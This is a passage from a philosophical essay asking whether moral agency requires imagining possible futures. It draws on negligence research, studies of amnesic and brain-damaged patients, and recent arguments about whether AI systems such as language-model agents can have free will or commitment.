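### Responding to reasons

In a 1998 book, Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of responsibility to fit cases like Jones's. They distinguish regulative control, which requires alternatives, from guidance control, which does not. Suppose Black wants Jones to vote Republican and Jones does so on his own. Jones has guidance control if the ordinary deliberation that leads to his vote responds to reasons. There must be some scenario, such as one without Black, in which the reasons to vote for the Democrat are stronger and the same process of deliberation leads Jones to recognise them and vote accordingly.

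This is a fact about what Jones's deliberation *would* do, and it can be true even if he never thinks about the other scenario, just as a glass can be fragile without representing a hammer. To find out whether Jones responds to reasons, we have to consider what would have happened if his reasons had been different, but it does not follow that Jones does.

The predicting robot, for example, responds to the barrier at the corner by speeding up, but it never considers how it would have behaved without one. The cached robot would also speed up if it had a separate score for corners with barriers, and with enough such scores it would respond correctly to every circumstance its engineers had covered. So a system can, in principle, respond to reasons without prospection. It is much harder to see how such a system could respond to a danger that neither its designers nor its training had covered.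 Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern that includes some moral ones. Neither robot does this, since both respond only to penalties that somebody else has set.

Semler makes a similar demand. In her example, a woman dividing money between two people would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other. Semler calls this "regulative control", but it is closer to what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, since it concerns how the woman would respond to different reasons.

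### Blame for what people fail to foresee

People often blame others for harms they did not foresee. Under the US Model Penal Code of 1962, a person is reckless if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if she *should* have been aware of such a risk, even if she never thought of the harm. People blame a nurse who lets go of a pram on a hill because her mind is elsewhere, but not a toddler who does the same. The obvious explanation is that only the nurse could have thought of the danger. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended punishment for negligence on these grounds in 1961, arguing that it should depend on whether a person had the normal capacities to take care and a fair opportunity to use them. If Hart is right, moral agents must be able to think about what might happen, but they may be responsible even when they fail to do so.

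Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if she is to blame for being ignorant, and that this must go back to a moment when she knowingly did something wrong, such as skipping a safety check. Philosophers who think responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise also appeal to earlier choices. A violent drunk may have been unable to stop himself from punching someone, but he could have chosen not to drink. Many lapses, however, do not begin with a knowing wrong. A man who serves nuts to a friend, having forgotten her allergy, may never have decided to be careless. Rosen would conclude that the man is not to blame, which is consistent with his argument but conflicts with how most people judge such cases.

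The psychologists Nobes and Martin studied those judgements directly in *They Should Have Known Better*. They gave 343 people a story about Cynthia, who drives through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. In one version the pile contains only sticks, and in the other, two children are hiding there and she kills them. The story either said nothing about how careful she was or presented her as careful, negligent or reckless. Participants rated how much blame and punishment she deserved on scales from 0 to 10.

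Blame depended far more on Cynthia's care than on the outcome. The information about her care accounted for about 31% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the outcome for about 2%. Participants blamed her less when she was careful than in any other condition. But they did not blame the reckless Cynthia significantly more than the negligent one, although only the reckless one was aware of the risk. With fewer than 90 people in each of these conditions, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that when people think a driver should have seen a danger, whether she did see it has little effect on how much they blame her.

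Judgements of punishment, by contrast, depended more on the outcome than on Cynthia's care. When she was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks, 4 of 84 participants would have sent her to jail for at least a few weeks. When she was careful but killed the children, 14 of 41 would have done so, and when she was negligent or reckless and killed them, 71 of 89 would have. A second experiment, with 341 people, also found that negligence strongly affected blame, while the outcome affected it relatively little.

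In *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, Sarin and Cushman report a result that partly conflicts with this. Their participants punished negligent people who caused no harm more than careful people who did. The stories may explain the difference, since two dead children are an unusually terrible outcome. Both sets of experiments still found that negligence counts against a person apart from the harm she causes.

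In *One thought too few*, Sarin and Cushman (2024) argue that people punish the failure of thought itself, even when no earlier choice led to it. Punishment can be useful in such cases because it makes the danger more likely to come to mind next time. According to *Varieties of Negligence* (2026), people's judgements also depend on how the failure came about, including whether the person lacked diligence.

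These findings concern whom people blame, and Rosen could say that this blame is often mistaken. They also support Hart's explanation only indirectly. Cynthia is an ordinary driver in every version of the story, so Nobes and Martin did not test how people judge someone who cannot foresee harm at all.

### Good action without deliberation

A different challenge comes from people who act well without thinking it through. Nomy Arpaly discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Huck is travelling on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning town and believes he is wronging Jim's owner, so he sets out to report Jim. But when two armed men ask who is on the raft, Huck finds he cannot report Jim and tells them his companion is white. Afterwards he thinks he was weak. Arpaly argues that Huck has come to see Jim as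 a fellow human being and deserves credit for acting on this, even though he does not recognise it as a moral reason.

Arpaly's example gives us good reason to doubt that moral agents must work out what is right before they do it, but much weaker reason to think they can act without prospection. Huck knows what will happen to Jim if he tells the truth, and without that knowledge it would be hard to see his lie as a way of protecting Jim. He then keeps the men away by letting them believe there is smallpox on the raft, which requires him to predict how frightened people will behave.

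Reflexes might make a better counterexample. A man throws out his arm to stop a stranger from stepping in front of a car, without time to think. He would have left the stranger alone if the car had been parked. If he also threw out his arm beside parked cars, it would look more like a tic than an attempt to help. His action can be for the stranger's sake because it depends on his understanding that moving cars can hurt people, even if he was not thinking about that.

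Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) require much less of a moral agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. On their account, an agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. An agent that can also cause moral good or evil is a moral agent. It needs no beliefs or desires, and Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality". The cached robot would seem to qualify while it is still learning, if it can do something unprompted, such as set off when its clock reaches eight. If the engineers then froze its scores, it would no longer be adaptable and would stop being a moral agent, even though it would behave at every corner as it had just before.

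Floridi and Sanders can accept this partly because they separate accountability from responsibility. If a program does harm, people may treat it as the source of the harm and modify or delete it, without blaming it as they would blame a person. This is practical because people can correct a program without first settling whether it has a mind. But it changes the meaning of "moral agent", and Semler describes such accounts as "highly revisionary". A system that is accountable in this sense is not a counterexample to a claim about beings that act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler recognises an intermediate kind of agent, whose actions can be morally wrong although it may not be responsible for them. She argues that the AI systems of the time were neither this kind of moral agent nor the kind that bears responsibility.

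### Semler's four capacities

Semler argues that moral agency requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and that a being could have all of these without consciousness. Her list does not include prospection, so if the list is complete, a moral agent might not need it.

However, some of these capacities seem to involve prospection. Semler explains intentional action in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. In one of her examples, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, which is something she has not yet done. Wanting the marker for this purpose requires her to represent only one expected outcome. Moral concepts sometimes concern the future too, since nobody could understand what a promise is without the idea of doing something later.

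Responsiveness to moral reasons is the part of moral agency that most clearly requires thought about what might happen. Semler says that Aleks must identify the bystander's injury as morally relevant and treat it as a reason against the quick path. He can do neither without some representation of an injury that has not happened.

Semler's account of moral understanding uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including the ability to draw the right conclusion in a case similar but not identical to a familiar one. Someone who understands why it is wrong to speed past a blind corner could say whether it would still be wrong if the wall blocking the view were made of glass. To do so, she has to suppose one difference and work out what would follow. So Semler's account seems to require prospection as part of other capacities rather than as a fifth one.

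Carissa Véliz, whom Semler quotes, thinks that moral agents must also be able to feel. On her view, people considering an action imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this motivates them. Semler replies that an agent without consciousness could still want others to do well, and act on that desire.

Locke's example of a drunkard gives a reason to take the problem of motivation seriously. The man sees that he is losing his health and his money, and between drinking bouts he resolves to stop. At the usual hour the craving returns, and he goes back to the tavern though he still sees the harm. Locke concluded that an absent good does not move people until they feel uneasy without it. An agent without consciousness could not feel uneasy, and Semler accepts that something else would have to motivate it.

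## Patients who cannot imagine their own future

In *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency*, Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett (2010) argue that making plans, committing to them and acting on them later all require a self that extends through time, one that a person inhabits in memory and imagination. On their view, moral agency and moral judgement both require this mental time travel. That is much more than the ability to represent a harm that has not happened, which Locke's drunkard had.

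Mental time travel, in Gerrans and Kennett's sense, is something a person actively does, so it doesn't include a flashback that a soldier cannot stop or a mere belief that one will be in Leeds on Friday.

### The argument from normativity

Gerrans and Kennett argue as follows:

1. Moral judgements are essentially normative, which roughly means that they bear on what someone has reason to do.
2. A moral judgement can be normative only for a moral agent.
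3. Therefore, only a moral agent can make moral judgements.
4. Moral agency requires mental time travel.
5. Therefore, moral judgement requires mental time travel.

The fourth step depends on a view about how commitments motivate people. A man who resolves in January to exercise every week gives himself a reason to exercise in March that he would not otherwise have had. According to Gerrans and Kennett, this reason can compete with the comfort of his sofa because mental time travel makes the reason vivid to him.

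Their main critics, Fileva and Tresan (2019), agree in *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* that people often judge in this way. In their example, Sally wonders whether her mother was wrong to keep her from her father after the divorce, and tries to recall what it was like to be his daughter. But they deny that moral judgement requires doing so, and they also attack the second step. Externalists hold that a person can recognise a moral requirement without caring about it, just as he can know the rules of etiquette without caring about them. They would say that a man who believes cheating is wrong but feels nothing against it has still made a moral judgement. As Fileva and Tresan point out, Gerrans and Kennett rule this out only by assuming that moral requirements are requirements of reason, and that nothing is normative for a being that is not a rational agent. Externalists typically reject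 the first assumption, and many reject both.

Fileva and Tresan add that moral agency may depend on the ability to make moral judgements, rather than the reverse. Perhaps a moral agent needs both the ability to make moral judgements and the ability to be guided by them. In that case, somebody could make moral judgements without being a moral agent.

Whether moral agents need to imagine their own future depends only on the fourth step, which the other steps do not support. Gerrans and Kennett defend the fourth step largely with evidence from patients with brain damage.

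### Four patients

E.V.R. had lost tissue from both frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported his answers to questions about other people's conduct, which his examiners found sensible. He said a man with three starving children was wrong to steal food and should have begged for it. He also said a psychiatrist was wrong to turn away a patient who had killed a fellow castaway for food, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat people. But choosing a restaurant could take E.V.R. hours. He discussed each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, drove round to see how busy they were, and still could not decide.

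Gerrans and Kennett think E.V.R. kept his impersonal knowledge but could not turn it into judgements about what he himself should do. Fileva and Tresan reply that choosing a restaurant need not involve a moral judgement, and that nobody reported that he found it easier to choose for others. He was also reluctant to say whether a fictional husband should steal a drug for his dying wife. Other patients with similar damage do make moral judgements about what they would do, though they approve more often than healthy people of harming one person to save several.

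Damasio instead suggested that E.V.R. could still reason but no longer had the feelings that normally make one option seem better than another. On his account, reasoning was enough in a laboratory, where E.V.R. had only a few options, described in words. Gerrans and Kennett object that this leaves out the autobiographical setting in which people choose, but Fileva and Tresan say that the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. Zarpentine (2016), in *Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect*, argues that Gerrans and Kennett also misinterpret the evidence on this kind of brain damage.

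*Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency* (Gerrans and Kennett, 2017), a reply to Zarpentine, puts more weight on feeling. It says that people who cannot "feel the future" cannot imaginatively inhabit it, and that the resulting damage to their agency can be a matter of degree. This view is closer to Damasio's explanation, since both now trace the indecision to a missing feeling about the options. It is also harder to test, because a patient who has lost only part of the ability may still be an agent to some extent.

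The second patient, whom Donald Stuss described in 1991, had amnesia and could not return to full-time work. Stuss asked her to sit in her supervisor's chair and assess the employee who had been sitting opposite, meaning herself. She recommended that the employee stay off the road and apply for a disability pension, and she set out a sensible way to find the best one. When she moved back to her own chair and Stuss asked for similar judgements about her own life, she said she was determined to return to work and would be back to her old level within a year or two.

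Gerrans and Kennett attribute this to the same gap between impersonal knowledge and personal judgement. Fileva and Tresan attribute it to ordinary wishful thinking, which eased while she played the part of someone less biased. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing her with people who had equally poor prospects but intact memories. Either way, she misjudged her chances of recovery, which is not a failure of moral judgement.

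H.M. had an operation for epilepsy in 1953 that left him almost unable to form new memories. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, described him as courteous and altruistic, with high standards for his own conduct. He told her he was glad that what his surgeon had learned from him had helped others. He had once dreamed of becoming a neurosurgeon but said he could not because he wore glasses. He explained that blood might spurt onto them, causing him to miss his target and hurt the patient.

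Fileva and Tresan regard this as H.M.'s moral judgement about himself, and think it odd to deny that he was a moral agent, though a limited one. He certainly refers to a harm that has not happened. But he could have been repeating an explanation he had worked out before the operation, and Corkin's anecdotes do not measure how well he could imagine his own future.

K.C. fits the argument better. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, he kept much of his general knowledge but could not recall any event from his life as something he had experienced. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day, K.C. could not say and described his mind as blank. Fileva and Tresan call him the best test case because he was the only patient they knew of whose sole cognitive impairment was in mental time travel. They were not aware of any test of his moral judgement.

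### The judge who wakes up in Malaysia

In their rejoinder, *Autonoesis and Moral Agency*, Gerrans and Kennett say that "autonoetic" awareness, the feeling that an experience is one's own, is what matters. This feeling need not be rich or vivid, and people may notice it only when it is gone. A patient called R.B. could picture himself studying with friends in his hall of residence, but the memory felt like something another person had described to him. Gerrans and Kennett think that people who cannot experience their earlier principles as their own are compromised as agents.

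Gerrans and Kennett imagine a judge with amnesia who knows the law and reasons well. She forgets every case she decides, but when a similar one comes up, she weighs the arguments again and reaches the same correct decision. Many people would call her a competent judge. One morning she wakes up in Malaysia and asks where her family are. Somebody explains that she decided to divorce, give her money to her children and move abroad. She understands the explanation, but the decision might as well have been another person's. They ask whether she is a full moral agent.

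The example makes it plausible that the judge has lost something important. She cannot stand by her decision, or regret it, in the way most people could. But if she drove up to a blind corner that morning, she would have the same reason to slow down as anyone else, and she could understand it. If she drove through at full speed and hit a child, her amnesia about the divorce would not excuse her. She seems to lack a sense of ownership over her past decisions, which may matter for keeping promises and for long projects, but she still seems able to act for moral reasons.

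Gerrans and Kennett say that the feeling of ownership can fail in different ways and to different degrees, which makes it hard to reach a firm verdict about R.B., H.M. or E.V.R.

### Choosing between sooner and later rewards

If people wait for future benefits only because they can feel them in advance, someone like K.C. should always choose the immediate reward. Psychologists study such choices by offering a smaller reward now or a larger one later, and varying the amounts until they find the immediate sum that a person values as much as the delayed one. A common formula for this sum is V = A / (1 + kD), where V is the present value of an amount A after a delay D, and k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. If a woman values £100 in 12 months as much as £60 today, her k is about 0.056 per month, and £100 in 24 months would be worth about £43 to her.

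In 2012 Donna Kwan, Carl Craver, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported that K.C. discounted future rewards about as steeply and consistently as healthy people. He often preferred the larger, later reward, although he could not imagine what he would do with the money or explain his choice. Craver has since disputed the common description of such patients as "stuck in time". In Washington University's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*, he says people who make this claim have not tested what the patients know about time.

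Imagination may still strengthen a person's concern for the future. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a later study in which amnesic patients again discounted future rewards about as much as healthy people did. Asking participants to imagine spending the later reward made the healthy people more willing to wait, but not the patients. Kwan and colleagues reported in 2015 that cues about personal events made some amnesic patients more willing to wait, so the effect may depend on the cue.

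Other evidence points towards a larger role for mental time travel. The review *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment discount the future more steeply as their memory and imagination of personal events decline. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, the region affected in many amnesic patients, also discount more steeply, according to *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*. But Alzheimer's disease damages much else, and rats have to learn about the delays by experience, whereas K.C. could read about them.

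K.C.'s results show that someone can take account of the future without imagining himself in it, but they are weaker evidence of how he did so. He may have reasoned that £100 is more than £60 and that a month is not long, or he may have followed a habit of waiting for larger rewards that he had learned before the accident. If he was following a habit, his choices were more like a cached policy than prospection.

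Damage to the hippocampus can impair even simple choices. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, a 2019 study, six amnesic patients chose between snacks more slowly and less consistently than fourteen healthy people of similar age, education and verbal intelligence.

### Moral dilemmas after hippocampal damage

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested moral judgement in five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides and eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. Each of the 50 short scenarios ended with a question about what the participant himself would do. Eighteen had no moral content, only decisions such as whether to steer a harvester towards the larger crop of turnips. Thirteen set a serious personal harm against a greater good. In one of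 these, the captain of a damaged submarine can save his crew only by shooting a dying man to preserve oxygen.

The patients accepted the harmful act in 33.8% of the thirteen hard dilemmas, and the healthy men in 65.0%. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on the other scenarios. For example, none of the patients would leave an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats, and hardly any of the healthy men would. The patients' answers also differed from those of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the region that E.V.R. had lost. In an earlier study, six people with this damage accepted the harmful act in 70.5% of the hard dilemmas.

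Afterwards, most of the healthy men said they had pictured the hard dilemmas in detail and weighed their horror at killing against the lives they would save. The patients mostly said they had followed their gut feeling that harming anyone was wrong. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not visualise the later benefits, so they decided based on their first emotional reaction.

Five patients are too few for a precise estimate. The patients also had stronger skin responses, a sign of emotional arousal, to every type of scenario, including the ones about turnips, so they may have been more anxious than the others. Still, they gave coherent answers about what they themselves would do. If Gerrans and Kennett were right that losing mental time travel destroys first-person moral judgement, we would expect the patients to be more like E.V.R., who was helpless when choosing a restaurant.

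*Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016) reported that amnesic patients with poor memory and imagination of personal events also made moral judgements. Like healthy people, these patients rejected the harmful act more often when they vividly imagined themselves in the scene. This is hard to reconcile with McCormick and colleagues' explanation. If vivid imagination makes people less willing to harm, patients who imagine less should be more willing, but the five men were less willing. Perhaps it matters whether a person pictures the man he would shoot or the crew he would save. Patients in both studies could make moral judgements, and the dispute is about what imagination adds.

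### A weaker requirement

Marques (2018), in *Does moral responsibility require mental time travel*, proposes that responsibility usually involves only "implicit prospection". She takes the idea from Gerrans and Sander, who describe it as an early stage of mental time travel that can guide action without any explicit picture of the future. In her example, she sees traffic on her usual way home, feels a little annoyed and takes the longer road. Past delays have left her with a feeling that inclines her toward that road, and she chooses it without listing the advantages of each route or imagining sitting in a queue.

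Marques accepts Fischer's view that responsibility requires guidance control. She argues that implicit prospection helps explain how people have this control, not that it is a new condition of responsibility. It lets people feel the drawbacks of different actions, so that they can respond to them. It also makes a plan feel like one's own, and Fischer requires the process behind an action to be the agent's own.

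Her proposal avoids the implausible requirement that people imagine their future before every responsible act. But her annoyance at the traffic, like the nurse's unease about her patient, might be only a cached value. The annoyance would be better evidence of prospection if it disappeared as soon as Marques heard on the radio that the queue was about to clear.

Gerrans and Sander support their idea with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and have to learn which ones pay best over time. Before healthy players can explain why a deck is bad, they sweat slightly when about to choose it and start to avoid it. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with hippocampal damage also showed skin responses before drawing, but they didn't develop a preference for any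 deck. A bodily reaction before a choice is therefore not enough to guide it.

Medeiros (2018), in *Undoing one's past*, argues that regret is as essential to moral agency as imagining the future, because a person who regrets a choice thinks about how things would have gone if she had chosen differently, and uses this to choose better next time. But McCormick and colleagues note that people with hippocampal damage can still reason about counterfactuals. So a patient might be able to learn from a mistake that somebody described to him, even if he could not relive it.

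### Psychopaths and the plans of other people

Neil Levy (2014) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that psychopaths who lack mental time travel deserve much less blame for harming people. He holds that blame should depend partly on what a wrongdoer intends and is aware of. Killing or injuring persons is especially wrong because it interferes with the plans and projects that shape their lives. Levy argues that to intend this kind of harm, one has to understand what it is to have such plans, which very probably requires mental time travel. Psychopaths without this ability can intend to cause pain, but their actions express something closer to what other people express when they harm an animal.

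The evidence that psychopaths have this deficit is mostly indirect. Levy cites their impulsiveness and unrealistic goals, such as a prisoner's plan to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect without being qualified for any. He also cites a study linking a callous, manipulative style to a feeling of being trapped in the present, but warns that its participants were not psychopaths. Poor planning could have other causes, such as a lack of interest in distant rewards.

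Levy acknowledges that he does not defend his accounts of blame and personhood. He also says his conclusion applies to each person only to the extent of that person's deficit, since some psychopaths plan successfully for years. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think that a wrongdoer's indifference to his victims is a reason to blame him, so they could treat the callousness Levy describes as grounds for more blame.

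The amnesic patient K.C. raises a further difficulty. If people needed mental time travel to understand that others have plans, he should have struggled to understand other people. But in 2007 Rosenbaum, Stuss and colleagues found that he did as well as healthy participants on tests of inferring what others think and feel. These tests did not cover long-term projects, and Levy could reply that K.C. remembered what it was to have them. Even so, his case suggests that people can understand others through general knowledge, without imagining their own future. If psychopaths cannot do this, the cause is probably something other than a problem with mental time travel.

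### What a single case can establish

A single person who was clearly a moral agent but clearly incapable of mental time travel would refute the claim that moral agency requires it. Even many patients who had lost both abilities could not prove the claim, because the same injury might have destroyed each ability separately. H.M. and K.C. therefore matter more to the debate than E.V.R. and Stuss's patient.

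A refutation still needs firm evidence both that these patients cannot imagine their own future and that they are still agents. Amnesia rarely removes all imagination of personal events. McCormick and colleagues' patients recalled an average of 33 details of their own past experiences in an interview, against 51 for healthy people, so they had lost only part of their ability to revisit the past. Researchers also disagree about what is missing. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* explains that a patient who describes the future poorly may be unable to come up with details, or unable to bind them together in space and time. The evidence of agency is also weak. A sensible answer to a dilemma shows moral judgement, but it doesn't show that the patient could act on that judgement the next day, after forgetting the conversation.

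Fileva and Tresan point out that even a perfect correlation would be evidence only about human beings. Human brains may happen to use the same machinery for imagining the future and for caring about it, but it would not follow that every possible agent must. They think we can conceive of an agent that knows what it has done and what it may do, and keeps to its principles, without experiencing any of it in imagination. Gerrans and Kennett reply that they would be happy to have made a claim about real human beings.

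Even that narrower claim could be true only of how people become moral agents, not of how they remain so. H.M. was 27 when he had his operation, and K.C. was 30 when he had his accident. Both had grown up remembering what they had done and imagining what they would do next, so their cases don't show whether a child who had never been able to do either would learn to keep a promise.

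## Arguments about whether a machine could act on possibilities

Patients with amnesia can show what humans need to act on the future, but a machine might do it by other means. Some philosophers and engineers deny that a machine could do it at all. They would say that when the predicting robot slows down at the blind corner, it carries out a calculation that could have had only one result, using numbers that have meaning only for its engineers.

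### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that many objections to free will in machines would also rule it out in people, since a human body also consists of parts that have no minds. He applies the same three conditions to both. An agent with free will must have intentional agency, meaning that it pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. It must also have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Unlike a sleepwalker, a competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions.

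List adapts his method from Dennett's intentional stance, but he treats a successful explanation in terms of beliefs and goals only as evidence of agency, not as its definition. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to drive.

He argues that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by its goals has already assumed that it has options. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter could choose among several parties, compared them against her preferences, and picked one on that basis. Without options, she would have had nothing to compare. An engineer who asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping likewise assumes that the car had options.

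But such an explanation may require only that the system *represents* options. Suppose the predicting robot's motor has a fault that it has no information about and that prevents it from going fast. At the corner, the robot compares the two speeds, selects the slower one and slows down. The risk to a child explains what it did, although it could not have gone faster. Locke's man in the locked room was in the same position. List could give the usual reply that the robot could still have selected the higher speed and failed to reach it. His argument would then establish only that the robot had a choice about what to try.

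To test for causal control, List asks two counterfactual questions. Without the mental state, would the person have refrained from the action? And if she had the same mental state in similar circumstances, would she act the same way? When a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes, both answers are yes. The predicting robot seems to pass too. If it had scored speed above 0, it would not have slowed down, and whenever it scores speed at −9, it slows down, in rain or sunshine. The exact pattern of voltages in its chips fails the test, because the robot would still have calculated −9 and slowed down if one voltage had been slightly different.

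The cached robot also passes, because it would have gone fast if its stored score had been above 0. List allows an agent to evaluate its options in any way from slow deliberation to instinct, so an agent could apparently meet his conditions without prospection.

The algorithms that computers run are deterministic, which seems to leave a machine with only one possible next step. List notes that almost 60% of the philosophers in a recent survey thought free will was compatible with determinism. Some of them hold that free will does not require alternative possibilities, so he cannot simply adopt their view. He relies instead on a distinction between levels of description.

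In List's terms, a machine can be deterministic at the level of its circuits and indeterministic at the level of agency, and free will requires alternatives only at the level of agency. For example, a machine might have four exact internal states, with state 1 always leading to state 3 and state 2 always leading to state 4. Described as an agent, the machine is "choosing a route" in states 1 and 2, "taking the main road" in state 3 and "taking the side street" in state 4. Anyone who knows the exact state can tell which road the machine will take, but the fact that it is choosing a route is compatible with either road.

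The machine's options may seem open only because the description leaves something out. A coin described only as "in the air" could also land either way, yet it has no choice. List can answer that we gain nothing by explaining a coin through beliefs and goals, whereas we often cannot explain people any other way. This answer helps us identify which systems have options in his sense, but it will not satisfy someone like van Inwagen, who wants to know whether the agent could have done otherwise given *everything* that was true beforehand.

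List uses a similar standard to avoid attributing free will to simple programs. A chess computer compares moves and picks the best, but a rule that takes each position to the next explains its play equally well. A simple rule also explains what the predicting robot does, so List would presumably class it with the chess computer. He attributes free will only where explaining a system as an agent is clearly better than the alternative, as it would be if the system were too complex to explain practicably in any other way. Because he treats the success of such an explanation as evidence of free will, better tools for examining the system might show that it never had free will, but they would not take it away.

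Free will alone would not make a machine a moral agent. List thinks great apes plausibly have free will, although they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires.

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) goes further and argues that some agents built on language models already have "functional free will". Such an agent combines a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting, so it can set its own goals, plan how to reach them and adjust its plans as things change. According to Mindplex's *AI agents show signs of free will*, Martela studied Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone with abilities like those of modern unmanned aircraft. The Debrief quotes him as saying that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that to understand and predict the latest AI agents, we need to assume they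 have free will.

Spitenik is a fictional drone, so the example can show at most that a machine *could* meet the conditions. For Voyager, the conclusion depends on whether goals and options explain its moves better than its program and instructions do. List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but does not claim that current systems have free will. He rejects Martela's distinction between functional and "physical" free will. The distinction could suggest that the functional kind is second-rate, whereas List thinks free will exists only at the level of agency.

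### Sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet (2026) denies that language models choose anything. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks a token. Suppose that after the words "At a blind corner, the robot should go", a model gives "slowly" a probability of 0.9 and "fast" a probability of 0.1. In a hundred runs, the procedure would pick "fast" about ten times, without any new reason to recommend speed.

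Engineers can change this proportion with a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "slowly" become 81 to 1. At T = 2, they become 3 to 1, so the model would recommend speed a quarter of the time, even though it has received no new information about corners.

Keshet concludes that random variation is not choice. List would agree, since he denies that free will requires unpredictability. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. Keshet's argument faces a difficulty because the random draw is only the last step. If engineers set the procedure always to take the most probable token, the model will recommend going slowly every time, and we can still ask where the 0.9 came from. We cannot tell from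 facts about sampling whether it came from predicting outcomes or from sentences about careful drivers.

Keshet also has an argument about commitment that does not depend on sampling:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself.
2. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. These abilities make up the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
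4. Systems based on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, lack these abilities.
5. Therefore, such systems are not morally responsible.

To explain the second step, Keshet compares a person with a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is none. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading. A model may write that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. He thinks the same is true of models that generate several lines of reasoning and select one. In his view, they select by probability, consistency or an outside score, without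 recognising reasons as reasons.

Keshet's argument for the fourth step leaves out part of how developers train current models. He describes how a model learns to predict the next token in existing text, says that training does not use sampling, and infers that the model has learned only patterns in language. But Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that developers also use reinforcement learning with feedback. In this stage a model typically generates its own answers by sampling, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so the model learns partly from the results of its own outputs. This makes it harder to infer what a model lacks from how it learned to predict text, though it does not prove that the model's states mean anything to it.

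Even a network that had learned only to predict text might have beliefs. List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that an accurate picture of the world could help a network make its predictions, just as it helps a person work out how to get from Prague to Toronto. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether such networks have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

An AI agent might also record a plan and discard options that conflict with it, as Bratman's traveller does. Keshet would reply that neither this behaviour nor the internal organisation behind it amounts to commitment unless the plan means something to the agent. He accepts that such meaning may have a physical basis, so he needs to explain why brains can have it and artificial networks cannot. He argues that a model trained on text learns only how symbols relate to other symbols. This argument is harder to apply to models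 that also process images or sound. He responds that text still dominates what they produce, but that claim is about particular models and might not hold for later ones.

### Goals that come from outside

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. A bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. The paper argues that an AI system optimises an outcome someone else specified and cannot go beyond its training, so it only appears to have goals.

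However, the bacterium did not choose survival as its goal. Natural selection gave it the tendency to survive, much as training gives a network its tendencies. People also act on goals set by others, as when a taxi driver goes where a passenger asks. Chai and Railton argue that a driverless taxi would be of little use if passengers had to specify every manoeuvre, so a system may have to work out a great deal for itself. They accept that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, whereas people can revise their own. But they note that the underlying models learn from large amounts of data, not from rules written by a programmer, and that recent methods allow some agents to adapt during a task.

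Formosa and colleagues have a stronger argument about full autonomy, which they think requires setting one's own goals, having a range of worthwhile options, and being able to question one's values. They illustrate the need for worthwhile options with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can choose whether to drink a drop of water now or later but can hardly direct his own life. Current AI systems can weigh options, but Formosa and colleagues argue that these systems cannot examine and revise the values they use to do so. This makes them resemble people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing.

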